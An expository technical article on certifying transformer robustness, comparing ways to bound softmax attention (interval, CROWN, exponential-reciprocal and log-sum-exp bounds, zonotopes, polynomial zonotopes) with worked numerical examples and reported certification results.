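# Bounding softmax attention in transformer verification: score intervals, relaxation slack and exact optimisation

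## Robustness certificates and the place of softmax in them

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on an entire set of inputs. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, so it can miss small changes that flip a classifier's answer, such as an alteration to an image that no viewer would notice or the swap of one word for a synonym. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that none exist within a stated distance of a given input, and a successful proof is called a certificate.

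Verifiers for plain feedforward networks are now practical, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers, remains harder to verify. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) attributes this difficulty to softmax attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information from different words or image patches. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, so changing any one number generally shifts all the weights. A verifier usually has only a range for each input number and must use those ranges to bound the output. If that bound is loose, the verifier can fail to certify a network that is robust.

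### The robustness question

Formal proof needs a formal property. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that writing down exactly which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Robustness is easier to state. A classifier f computes one number per class and predicts the class with the largest. For an input x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class y, and a rival class t, the margin is

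m_t(x) = f_y(x) − f_t(x).

The robustness question is whether m_t(x) stays positive for every rival t and every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius. The norm determines which inputs satisfy this condition. Under the maximum norm, each pixel of an image may change by up to ε independently of the others. For text, *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verification method for this architecture, lets the embeddings of chosen words (the vectors that represent them inside the model) move by up to ε each and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed.

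Answering the question exactly means finding the smallest margin in the ball, which is NP-hard even for simple networks, so exact methods scale badly. A lower bound L on the smallest margin is often enough. If L is positive for every rival class, no input in the ball changes the prediction. A zero or negative L is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. For a verifier that computes a lower bound L, this means L never exceeds the true minimum. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it answers yes or no on every problem. Fast verifiers are typically sound but incomplete.

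Failing to certify an input therefore doesn't show that the input is fragile, which requires a counterexample, a point in the ball where the margin is zero or negative. The annual competition for these tools scores the two outcomes differently. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the term "false alarm" for a bound that violates the property when the network itself does not. Because of false alarms, the share of inputs that a sound verifier certifies is only a lower bound on the share that are robust. The share for which attacks find no counterexample is an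 upper bound.

Soundness proofs usually assume that networks are computed in exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this discrepancy to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. In what follows, "sound" means sound in real arithmetic unless the text mentions rounding.

### Interval bounds and CROWN on a small network

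Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and a single output, which is the margin:

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and h₂ = x₁

r₁ = ReLU(h₁) and r₂ = ReLU(h₂), where ReLU(h) = max(h, 0)

m = r₁ − 3r₂ + 1.2

The nominal input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.2. With ε = 1 in the maximum norm, x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. The smallest margin on this square is 0.2, at the corner (1, −1). Since this is positive, the prediction is robust, and a good verifier should be able to prove it.

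Interval bounds, the simplest method, carry a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network, one operation at a time. Here h₁ lies in [−2, 4] and h₂ in [−1, 1], so r₁ lies in [0, 4] and r₂ in [0, 1]. The worst combination is r₁ = 0 with r₂ = 1, which gives m ≥ 0 − 3 + 1.2 = −1.8. This bound is sound but far below 0.2, because the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on x₁. For r₂ to equal 1, x₁ must be 1, and then r₁ is at least 2.

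Bound propagation with linear functions keeps some of that information. The standard method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines that are valid over the interval of its input. For a ReLU whose input h ranges over [h⁻, h⁺], with h⁻ negative and h⁺ positive, the usual upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

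ReLU(h) ≤ h⁺(h − h⁻) / (h⁺ − h⁻).

The lower line is αh, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid.

CROWN then starts from the output and substitutes backwards. At each neuron it has to pick one of the two lines, and the sign of the neuron's coefficient settles which. A lower bound on m needs the lower line where the coefficient is positive. Where the coefficient is negative it needs the upper line, because subtracting something too large can only push the result down. In the example r₁ has coefficient +1, so r₁ gives way to its lower line, here h₁ itself (α = 1). The coefficient of r₂ is −3, so r₂ gives way to its upper line, (h₂ + 1)/2. This yields

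m ≥ h₁ − 3(h₂ + 1)/2 + 1.2 = 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.7.

Using the wrong line would make the bound unsound. If we used the lower line r₂ ≥ 0 instead of the upper one, the bound at the corner (1, −1) would be 3.2, but the actual margin there is 0.2.

The result is a linear function of the input, and its minimum over the ball has a closed form. For the maximum norm, the minimum is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which here gives 0.7 − (0.5 + 1) = −0.8. This still fails to certify robustness, but it is 1 higher than the interval bound because the contributions of x₁ through the two neurons partly cancel before the minimum is taken. In a deeper network, the same substitution continues layer by layer back to the input, and treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output gives its interval. The method is fast. Zhang and colleagues reported a certified bound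 for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

Two refinements matter for later comparisons. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, α-CROWN, which tunes the free slopes α by gradient steps to make the final lower bound as large as possible. In the example, the best slope is α = 0.75, which cancels x₁ and raises the bound to −0.3. The second, branch and bound, splits the problem into smaller regions and bounds each one separately until it proves or disproves the property or runs out of time. In the example, a single split at x₁ = 0 is enough to certify the property. Where x₁ is negative, r₂ is zero and the margin is at least 1.2. Where x₁ is positive, both ReLUs are linear, so the margin is exactly −x₁ + x₂ + 2.2 and its minimum is 0.2. The certificate therefore succeeds with no slack. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two techniques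 and won the 2026 competition.

The same ordering of methods appears in transformers, with much larger differences. Shi and colleagues computed the largest Euclidean radius they could certify around one word of a Yelp review, averaged over ten correctly classified reviews. For a one-layer transformer, linear bounds certified a radius of 0.483 and interval bounds 0.00031. For three layers the figures were 0.072 and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so interval bounds alone are close to useless at this depth. The nearest word that changes the prediction is on average about 1.0 away in the one-layer model and 1.1 away in the three-layer model. Linear bounds certified roughly half of that distance with one layer and only 7% with three.

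### One attention head

A transformer handles its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, and holds a vector H_j for each. An attention head lets each token draw on the others. It applies three learned affine maps, which produce a query, a key and a value for every token:

q_i = W_Q H_i + b_Q, k_j = W_K H_j + b_K, v_j = W_V H_j + b_V.

The score of key j for query i is a scaled inner product,

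s_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d + μ_ij,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and μ_ij is a fixed term for masking or position. Softmax turns the scores of one query into attention weights, and the head's output for that query is the weighted sum of the values:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir), o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

The scores for a single query i form one row. With K keys, a row has K scores and K weights.

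An attention head is harder to bound than a ReLU, which depends on one number, because each attention weight depends on all K scores through the shared denominator. The head also multiplies quantities that both vary with the input, first queries by keys and then weights by values. Shi and colleagues derived linear bounds for the products, the exponentials, the division and the weighted sum in turn. The alternative is to keep the softmax whole and work out which bounds on it the rest of the verification requires.

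### From the margin to one row's problem

Suppose the backward pass has travelled from the margin down to the output of the attention layer. The part of the network after that layer, the suffix, now appears only as a linear lower bound,

m(x) ≥ β + Σ_i γ_i · H_i⁺(x),

in which β and the vectors γ_i are fixed numbers and H_i⁺ is the state of token i after attention. In the usual design that state is H_i⁺ = H_i + b_O + W_O o_i: the old state plus a linear map of the head's output. Substituting the weighted sum for o_i shows how the attention weights of row i enter the margin:

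Σ_j a_ij (η_i · v_j(x)), where η_i = W_Oᵀ γ_i.

The factor η_i · v_j(x) still depends on the input, because the values do. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi replace it with a number c_ij that is a proven lower bound on it for every allowed input. When the value is an affine function of the input and the input ranges over a box, c_ij can be computed directly by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper end. The replacement is sound because attention weights are never negative, so lowering what a weight multiplies cannot raise the sum. The row's contribution to the margin is then at least Σ_j c_ij a_ij, a fixed linear function of the attention weights.

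The verifier also needs to know where the scores can be. It can run CROWN on each score as though the score were an output, or it can fall back on the interval-product rule. Suppose that coordinate r of the query lies in [q_r⁻, q_r⁺] and coordinate r of the key in [k_r⁻, k_r⁺]. Their product is linear in each factor when the other is held still, so its extremes occur at the ends of the intervals. Four products cover every case:

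p_r⁻ = the smallest of q_r⁻k_r⁻, q_r⁻k_r⁺, q_r⁺k_r⁻, q_r⁺k_r⁺

p_r⁺ = the largest of the same four

Adding over the coordinates gives the interval for the score of key j:

ℓ_j = μ_j + (1/√d) Σ_r p_r⁻ and u_j = μ_j + (1/√d) Σ_r p_r⁺.

For example, suppose a query coordinate lies in [1, 2] and a key coordinate lies in [−1, 3]. The products of their endpoints are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so the product of the coordinates lies in [−2, 6]. If a second pair of coordinates has a product in [0, 2], the sum lies in [−2, 8], and dividing by √2 gives a score interval of about [−1.41, 5.66]. The rule is sound but gives wide intervals, because it lets each coordinate take its worst value independently of the others. Tighter bounds on query–key products exist, and any sound intervals will work in what follows.

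With the row index dropped, the task for one row is now complete:

minimise c · softmax(s) = Σ_j c_j exp(s_j) / Σ_j exp(s_j), subject to ℓ_j ≤ s_j ≤ u_j for j = 1, …, K.

The score box is the set of allowed score vectors. It contains every score vector the network can produce, so the minimum of the row's contribution over the box is a sound lower bound on that contribution. Adding the minima for all rows and heads to a lower bound on the terms without attention weights gives a lower bound on the margin.

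For example, let K = 3, let the coefficients be c = (−1, 0, 2), and let each score lie in [0, 1]. When all three scores are 0, each weight is 1/3 and the objective is 0.33. Raising only the first score to 1 changes the weights to about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the objective falls to −0.15. The sign of the row's contribution therefore depends on where the scores lie in the box, and a certificate must hold for the worst case. Since the weights are positive and sum to one, the objective is a weighted average of the coefficients and cannot fall below the smallest of them, here −1. This crude lower bound does not require score intervals, which are useful to the extent that they let a verifier prove a tighter one.

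The notation for a single row is the same throughout:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | number of keys in the row |
| s = (s_1, …, s_K) | scores, one per key |
| ℓ_j, u_j | proven lower and upper ends of s_j |
| a = softmax(s) | attention weights, positive and summing to one |
| c = (c_1, …, c_K) | objective coefficients, fixed before the minimisation |

Certifying a margin requires lower bounds, so "bound" on its own means a lower bound on c · softmax(s). Upper bounds follow from lower bounds, because the largest value of c · softmax(s) over the box is the negative of the smallest value of (−c) · softmax(s).

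## Bounds on the individual softmax outputs

Most verifiers bound each attention weight by a simpler function of the scores, then multiply those bounds by the objective coefficients and add them up, instead of minimising c · softmax(s) directly. On one image classifier discussed below, a verifier certifies 30% or 72% of the test images, depending on the function chosen.

It helps to rewrite the weight first. Take key 1, since the other keys work in the same way. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(s_1) gives

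a_1 = 1/q, where q = 1 + Σ_{j≥2} exp(z_j) and z_j = s_j − s_1.

The weight therefore depends only on the differences z_j between the other scores and its own, and it falls when any z_j rises. If the scores lie in a score box, z_j lies between z_j⁻ = ℓ_j − u_1 and z_j⁺ = u_j − ℓ_1. A verifier may get a narrower interval by bounding s_j − s_1 directly, and it can use that interval in the same formulas.

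To compare the methods on a small example, let K = 2 and let z = s_2 − s_1 lie in [−2, 2], as it does when both scores lie in [−1, 1]. At z = 0, the centre of the interval, the true weight is 0.5, so good lower and upper bounds should both be close to 0.5 there.

### Constant and linear bounds

The simplest bounds use only the ends of the intervals. Since q is largest when every z_j is at its upper end and smallest when every z_j is at its lower end,

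q⁻ = 1 + Σ exp(z_j⁻), q⁺ = 1 + Σ exp(z_j⁺), and 1/q⁺ ≤ a_1 ≤ 1/q⁻.

In the example, exp(2) ≈ 7.389 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so q lies in [1.135, 8.389] and the weight in [0.119, 0.881]. These are the exact extremes of a single weight over a score box, because the box allows s_1 to sit at one end of its range while all the other scores sit at the opposite end of theirs. No constant bounds can be tighter, but they do not capture how the weight changes with the scores. CROWN's backward pass cannot substitute any further once it reaches a constant bound, so it loses any cancellation between this weight and other quantities that depend on the same input.

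Linear bounds keep some of that dependence. Shi and colleagues enclosed the exponential and the reciprocal between straight lines, as CROWN does with a ReLU, and composed the results. They kept exp(s_1) as a separate numerator, so they also had to relax its product with the reciprocal of the sum. For a product xy with x ≥ x⁻ and y ≥ y⁻, their lower bound is

xy ≥ y⁻x + x⁻y − x⁻y⁻,

which is just the statement that (x − x⁻)(y − y⁻) is not negative. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, worked with score differences, as in the formula for a_1 above, and so avoided this extra multiplication.

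Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, combined the strengths of the two versions into one linear bound, which they used as their baseline. They constructed it in three steps.

The exponential curves upwards, so the chord between its end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Replacing every exponential in q by its chord gives an upper bound C(z) on q. Replacing every exponential by its tangent at a point θ_j gives a lower bound:

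T(z) = 1 + Σ_{j≥2} exp(θ_j)(z_j − θ_j + 1).

The tangent point θ_j is the smaller of z_j⁻ + 1 and the point where the tangent is parallel to the chord. The parallel tangent minimises the area between the two lines, and the limit θ_j ≤ z_j⁻ + 1 keeps the tangent nonnegative on the interval.

The next step is to bound the reciprocal 1/q, where q now ranges from T⁻, the smallest value of T, up to q⁺. The reciprocal also curves upwards, so a tangent again bounds it from below and a chord bounds it from above.

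Composing the pieces gives the final bounds. A large q means a small weight, so the lower bound on the weight uses C and the upper bound uses T:

L_lin = (1/θ)(2 − C(z)/θ), with θ = max{√(T⁻q⁺), q⁺/2}

U_lin = 1/T⁻ + 1/q⁺ − T(z)/(T⁻q⁺)

In the example, the chord has slope (7.389 − 0.135)/4 ≈ 1.813, and a parallel tangent would touch the curve at log 1.813 ≈ 0.595. The other candidate, −2 + 1 = −1, is smaller, so θ_2 = −1 and T(z) = 1 + 0.368(z + 2). At z = 0 this gives T = 1.736, while the chord gives C = 1 + (0.135 + 7.389)/2 = 4.762. The smallest value of T is 1, at z = −2. The reciprocal's tangent point is θ = max{2.896, 4.195} = 4.195. Hence

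L_lin = (1/4.195)(2 − 4.762/4.195) ≈ 0.206

U_lin = 1 + 0.119 − 0.119 × 1.736 ≈ 0.912

The upper bound is looser than the constant bound of 0.881 because the tangent reaches zero at the left end of the interval, where the true exponential is 0.135. The verifier must then allow q to be as small as 1, although q cannot be less than 1.135, so the chord of the reciprocal starts too high. Both relaxations are sound, but the error in the first loosens the second.

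### Exponential-reciprocal and log-sum-exp bounds

Wei and colleagues noticed that many of these straight lines are unnecessary if the verifier can handle curves. A convex optimisation solver accepts any lower bound that is a convex function (one that curves upwards) and any upper bound that is concave (one that curves downwards). Their exponential-reciprocal bounds, ER for short, keep the same decomposition but use a straight line only where the true function bends the wrong way:

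L_ER = 1/C(z)

U_ER = 1/q⁻ + 1/q⁺ − q(z)/(q⁻q⁺)

The lower bound keeps the true reciprocal and relaxes only the exponentials. The upper bound keeps the true sum of exponentials and relaxes only the reciprocal, over the correct range [q⁻, q⁺]. At z = 0 the true q is 2, so

L_ER = 1/4.762 ≈ 0.210

U_ER = 0.881 + 0.119 − 0.881 × 0.119 × 2 ≈ 0.790

Their log-sum-exp bounds, or LSE, take a different route. They write the weight as a_1 = exp(−log q). The function log q is a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and it is much flatter than q itself, so a chord across it loses less. With two keys, let λ = (z − z⁻)/(z⁺ − z⁻) be the fraction of the interval that z has covered. Replacing log q by its chord gives

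L_LSE = (1/q⁺)^λ (1/q⁻)^(1−λ).

For the upper bound, the exponential gives way to a chord between its values at −log q⁺ and −log q⁻:

U_LSE = 1/q⁺ + (1/q⁻ − 1/q⁺) · (log q⁺ − log q(z))/(log q⁺ − log q⁻).

At the centre, λ is 1/2 and the lower bound is √(0.119 × 0.881) ≈ 0.324. For the upper bound, log q⁺ = 2.127, log q⁻ = 0.127 and log 2 = 0.693. The fraction is therefore (2.127 − 0.693)/2 = 0.717, and the bound is 0.119 + 0.762 × 0.717 ≈ 0.665.

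| Bound at z = 0 (true weight 0.5) | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 | 0.706 |
| ER | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.580 |
| LSE | 0.324 | 0.665 | 0.341 |

Wei and colleagues proved that this order is no accident of the example, with one restriction:

L_lin ≤ L_ER ≤ L_LSE ≤ a_1 ≤ U_LSE ≤ U_ER ≤ U_lin,

where the step L_ER ≤ L_LSE holds in general only for K = 2. The constant bounds have no fixed place in the chain, as the linear upper bound of 0.912 has already shown.

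With two keys, the LSE lower bound is at least as tight as the ER one. ER divides 1 by a weighted arithmetic mean of q⁻ and q⁺, while LSE divides 1 by the geometric mean with the same weights, which is never larger. In the example, the arithmetic mean is 4.762 and the geometric mean is 3.086, so the lower bounds are 0.210 for ER and 0.324 for LSE. The LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER one for any number of keys. U_ER is linear in q, and U_LSE equals it at q⁻ and q⁺ but lies below it in between because −log q is convex.

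With three or more keys, log q depends on several differences at once and no longer has a single chord. Wei and colleagues instead put chords inside the logarithm, which gives

L_LSE = exp(s_1) / Σ_j chord_j(s_j),

where chord_j is the chord of the exponential over [ℓ_j, u_j]. Suppose that three scores all lie in [0, 1]. At the centre of the box the true weight is 0.333, the ER lower bound is 0.245 and this LSE bound is 0.296, so LSE still wins. Now move the first score's interval to [4, 5]. The true weight at the centre is 0.965, ER gives 0.946 and LSE only 0.855. That is even below the constant bound, which is 0.909.

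A variant called LSE* deals with this case. Before drawing the chords, it finds the key whose score interval has the highest midpoint and subtracts that key's score from every score. Most exponents then become negative, where the exponential is flat and a chord fits it well. However, the subtraction widens the intervals, because the difference of two uncertain scores is more uncertain than either score. When key 1 has the highest midpoint, LSE* is identical to ER. Neither variant always gives the tighter bound, but both are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the larger bound.

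CROWN substitutes linear functions, so it cannot use curved bounds. For such verifiers, Wei and colleagues replace each curved bound with a tangent plane. This is sound because a tangent to a convex lower bound never rises above it, and a tangent to a concave upper bound never falls below it. In the two-key example, the tangent to the LSE lower bound at z = 0 is 0.324 − 0.162z. It matches the curved bound's value of 0.324 at z = 0 but is looser elsewhere, falling to 0 at z = 2, where the true weight is 0.119. Unlike the older linear bounds, it linearises only once, after composing the whole function, so errors do not build up from step to step. The linear form also fits easily into existing tools. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, auto_LiRPA, a software library for CROWN-style bound propagation, also gives softmax an affine relaxation before taking the objective into account.

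### What the tighter bounds certified in 2023

Wei and colleagues first tested the bounds without a network. They drew random attention weights, converted them to scores, placed a box around each score vector and averaged the distance between each bound and the true weight over 1,000 points in each of 100 boxes. The LSE upper bound was consistently about twice as close as ER's. For weights that tend to be small, the old linear upper bound's average gap was at least ten times that of the constant bound. The old linear lower bound was nearly as close as ER's. Of the two LSE lower bounds, the plain one was closer when the largest weight averaged below about 0.8, and LSE* was closer when it averaged above about 0.9.

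They then ran the tangent planes inside a CROWN-type verifier on three image classifiers with self-attention, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The training included adversarial examples. The table gives the share of the first 500 test images that each bound certified, at one perturbation radius per network:

| Network (accuracy) | Radius | Linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
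| Small (89.2%) | 4/256 | 74.0% | 83.6% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Medium (98.2%) | 5/256 | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Large (99%) | 6/256 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 11.6% |

The columns differ only in how they treat softmax, so on the medium network the old relaxation alone lowered the certified rate by more than 40 percentage points. On the large network, LSE* certifies seven times as many images as the linear bounds but still fails on almost nine in ten. The result does not show how many of those failures come from softmax and how many from other relaxations or from images that really are fragile.

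The best bound also varied from image to image. Across the nine combinations of network and radius, LSE* alone certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and running all four bounds raised the total to 2,628.

The gains on text were small. For a transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset with 74% accuracy, the certified rate at a radius of 0.16 rose from 26.4% with linear bounds to 28.2% with plain LSE, the best of the four bounds. At radii of 0.02 and 0.04, the certified rate was the same for all four.

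Wei and colleagues also tested the curved bounds directly with a convex solver, using them to bound how much an adversary could degrade the probability estimates of an ensemble of five networks. For MNIST at a radius of 4/256, the certified worst case for the average log loss (lower is better) fell from 0.726 with linear bounds to 0.690 with LSE* and the LSE upper bound. The time per image rose from about 11 seconds to 92, although the solver was general-purpose and had not been tuned for the task. On an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the ER lower bound did slightly better than LSE*.

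These were the strongest softmax relaxations in the 2023 comparison. They are no longer the best available for a score box, since Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's exact solver gave higher bounds than LSE at every row length they tested.

### Zonotopes and the sum-to-one constraint

Each bound so far applies to a single weight. In the two-key example, the LSE upper bound on a_1 is 0.665 at the centre, and by symmetry the bound on a_2 is the same. These bounds add up to 1.33, though the weights must add up to 1. A verifier that multiplies such bounds by coefficients can therefore use a combination of weights that softmax never produces.

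A zonotope can keep quantities linked by describing them with shared variables. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along each of several fixed directions by any amount between −1 and 1. Each amount is a variable, called a noise symbol, and several coordinates can share it.

For example, let s_1 = e_1 and s_2 = e_1 + 0.5e_2, with both symbols between −1 and 1. Intervals give only s_1 in [−1, 1] and s_2 in [−1.5, 1.5], so the bound on s_2 − s_1 is [−2.5, 2.5]. In the zonotope, e_1 cancels, so s_2 − s_1 = 0.5e_2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This tightens the constant bounds on a_1 from [0.076, 0.924] to [0.378, 0.622] using the same softmax formula.

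DeepT, a verifier by Bonaert and colleagues, propagates zonotopes through an entire transformer. It extends the classical zonotope, whose symbols vary independently, to also represent perturbations bounded in the Euclidean norm or in the sum of absolute changes. For each operation, including dot products and softmax, DeepT has a rule that maps a zonotope of inputs to a zonotope containing all possible outputs. The softmax rule still uses separate linear relaxations of the exponential and the reciprocal, each of which adds a new symbol for its error.

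Bonaert and colleagues also made use of the fact that the weights sum to one, which Shi and colleagues had not. Shared symbols make this constraint useful. Suppose the relaxed weights of a two-key row are

a_1 = 0.5 + 0.3e_1 + 0.1e_2 and a_2 = 0.5 − 0.3e_1 + 0.1e_3,

where e_2 and e_3 are the error symbols. Their sum is 1 + 0.1(e_2 + e_3), and it can equal 1 only if e_3 = −e_2. Two errors that looked independent turn out to be the same error with opposite signs, and the verifier can carry one symbol forward in place of two.

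In Bonaert and colleagues' tests, DeepT certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than those of the previous state of the art. It also certified sentences against attacks that can replace every word with any of its synonyms, where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. The 28-fold gain reflects DeepT's whole design, so it can't be attributed to the sum-to-one constraint on the softmax outputs alone. The extra precision makes DeepT slower than Shi and colleagues' method, even though DeepT periodically merges noise symbols to limit their number.

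Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, found a way to impose the constraint in a CROWN-type verifier, which has no noise symbols. Their method certifies systems that read text in photographs, such as number plates. It begins with the bounds of Wei and colleagues on each weight. It then picks one weight, a_k, throws away that weight's own bounds and defines it through the others:

a_k = 1 − Σ_{i≠k} a_i.

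This equation is linear, so backward substitution handles it exactly, and the weights now always sum to 1. The implied interval for a_k is as wide as all the other intervals combined. That width is smallest when a_k is the weight whose own interval is widest, so this is the weight to replace.

Suppose that a_1 lies in [0.2, 0.8] and that a_2 and a_3 each lie in [0.1, 0.3]. Then a_1 is the weight to replace, and its implied interval is [1 − 0.6, 1 − 0.2] = [0.4, 0.8]. The lower bound doubles and the upper bound is unchanged. However, the substitution can also loosen a bound. If the verifier had already proved that a_1 ≤ 0.7, the new expression would still allow values up to 0.8. This can well happen with many keys, because the width of the implied interval is the sum of the widths of all the other weights' intervals.

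In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the refinement nevertheless never reduced a certified rate. On small synthetic networks, it gave considerably narrower output bounds for softmax rows of 2 to 30 inputs. It also raised the certified rate on all six text datasets for both model types that contain softmax. With the refinement, a five-layer vision transformer of about 700,000 parameters had certified rates between 58.5% and 87.0% at a radius of 0.003, depending on the dataset, and between 11.5% and 41.5% at a radius of 0.01. Each rate is a percentage of the first 200 correctly classified images.

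### One plane for all the scores

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) argued in *GaLileo* that relaxing the exponentials and the reciprocal one at a time ignores how the scores act together. They set out to bound each softmax weight with a single plane over all K input scores. They describe the number of cases as the obstacle. A relaxation for a function of one variable usually distinguishes three cases, depending on how the function curves over the interval, so n variables give 3ⁿ combinations.

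GaLileo uses the fact that a weight rises with its own score and falls with every other. The weight is therefore smallest at one corner of the score box, and the lower plane equals the weight there. For each score, GaLileo takes the edge from that corner along which only that score changes. It sets the plane's slope in that direction to the smaller of the weight's slope at the corner and its average slope along the edge. It builds the upper plane the same way from the corner where the weight is largest. Each direction is calculated separately, so the number of cases grows in proportion to n.

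On transformers for the SST and Yelp review datasets, GaLileo reported certified radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues' method at similar running times, along with certificates for perturbations of three or more words. But the published formulas do not always give a sound bound. Take two keys with s_1 in [0, 1] and s_2 in [−1, 0]. The weight a_1 is smallest when both scores are 0, where it equals 0.5. Raising s_1 alone to 1 brings the weight to 0.731, an average slope of 0.231, and the slope at the corner is 0.25. GaLileo therefore uses 0.231. Lowering s_2 gives the same figures, so the lower plane is

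0.5 + 0.231s_1 − 0.231s_2.

At s_1 = 1 and s_2 = −1, the plane gives 0.962, but the true weight is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.881. The formula overestimates the weight because it computes each slope with the other scores fixed at the corner. Once s_1 has risen, the weight is closer to its upper limit of 1, so lowering s_2 adds less than it would at the corner.

The software may have used safer formulas than the paper prints. The original code is not public, so Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had to write their own version for their comparison. The factor of 3.24 should not count as a certified improvement until someone settles the question. The tangent planes of Wei and colleagues also involve all the scores at once, and their soundness follows directly from convexity.

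### Polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope can only express linear dependence on its symbols. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of them, such as e_1² or e_1e_2, so it can follow a curved set more closely. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used this representation to bound softmax.

Their construction starts from the log-sum-exp form. With three scores, let d_1 and d_2 be the differences between the two other scores and the score of key i. Then

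a_i = σ(−LSE_i), with LSE_i = d_1 + softplus(d_2 − d_1),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)). The subtractions are exact because the scores share symbols. That leaves two functions of one variable. For each of them the method computes the interval of possible inputs, fits a polynomial over that whole interval and adds a proven bound on the largest error. The polynomials are Chebyshev interpolants, which keep the error small across the interval. A Taylor polynomial matches the function at the centre and can be far off near the ends.

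Xie and Alanwar rejected the more obvious method of bounding the exponential and the reciprocal separately. When the scores are very uncertain, the computed range of the denominator can include zero, and the reciprocal then has no finite bound.

Where they present this method, Xie and Alanwar say that softmax had no sound set-level treatment before. That is too strong, because DeepT's 2021 softmax rule takes a zonotope of scores and returns a zonotope that contains every possible output. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that theirs is the first polynomial treatment, and they cite DeepT as one of the existing sound linear ones. This narrower claim is consistent with the earlier work described here.

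The size of the gain depends on the metric. In a test with three scores, a degree-1 relaxation produced an output set with 6.3 times the area of the true one. A degree-8 Taylor version reduced this to 3.6 times and a degree-8 Chebyshev version to 1.3 times, so the polynomial follows the shape of the softmax outputs much better than a linear relaxation.

A second test measured how far three scores centred on 1.5, 0 and −1 could all move while each method could still prove that the first weight stays the largest. The exact limit is 0.75, where the first two scores can meet. Interval arithmetic certified 0.456, the degree-1 Chebyshev version 0.614 and the degree-4 version 0.622, so degree 1 gave almost all of the improvement over intervals.

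The constant bounds from the beginning of this section do better than any of these on the same test. At a half-width of 0.69, the smallest possible first weight is 0.452 and the largest possible second weight is 0.450, so the exact ranges of these two weights are enough to prove the ordering. Polynomial zonotopes probably help after softmax, where later layers can still use the shared symbols. A test on three isolated scores cannot measure that benefit, and an attention row usually has many more than three keys.

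## Slack from relaxing softmax before the objective is applied

The relaxations described so far bound the attention weights before applying the objective coefficients. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi identify this order as a source of avoidable slack, which can be large even when the interval for each weight is as tight as possible.

### Choosing bounds by sign

Suppose that a verifier has functions L_j and U_j with L_j(s) ≤ a_j(s) ≤ U_j(s) for every s in the score box. They may be constants, planes or curves. The relaxation is independent of the objective if the verifier builds these functions without looking at c, so that the same functions serve every objective. The coefficients then play only two roles. The sign of c_j selects one of the two bounds, and its size multiplies the selected bound:

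R(s) = Σ_{c_j ≥ 0} c_j L_j(s) + Σ_{c_j < 0} c_j U_j(s).

This is the sign rule of CROWN's backward pass, which *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies to general computation graphs. The resulting bound is the minimum of R over the score box.

That bound can never exceed the true minimum over the box, and the proof takes two lines:

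1. Each term of R(s) is at most c_j a_j(s), so R(s) ≤ c · softmax(s) at every s in the box.
2. If s* is a score vector where c · softmax(s) is smallest, then min R ≤ R(s*) ≤ c · softmax(s*), which is the true minimum.

The second line also shows that the slack is at least the sum, over all keys, of |c_j| times the gap between a_j(s*) and the selected bound at s*. The slack can therefore be zero only if every selected bound with a nonzero coefficient is exact at the same score vector. Constant bounds generally fail this condition. The lower bound on a weight is exact when that key's score is at its lower end and all the others are at their upper ends, which cannot be true of two keys with uncertain scores at once.

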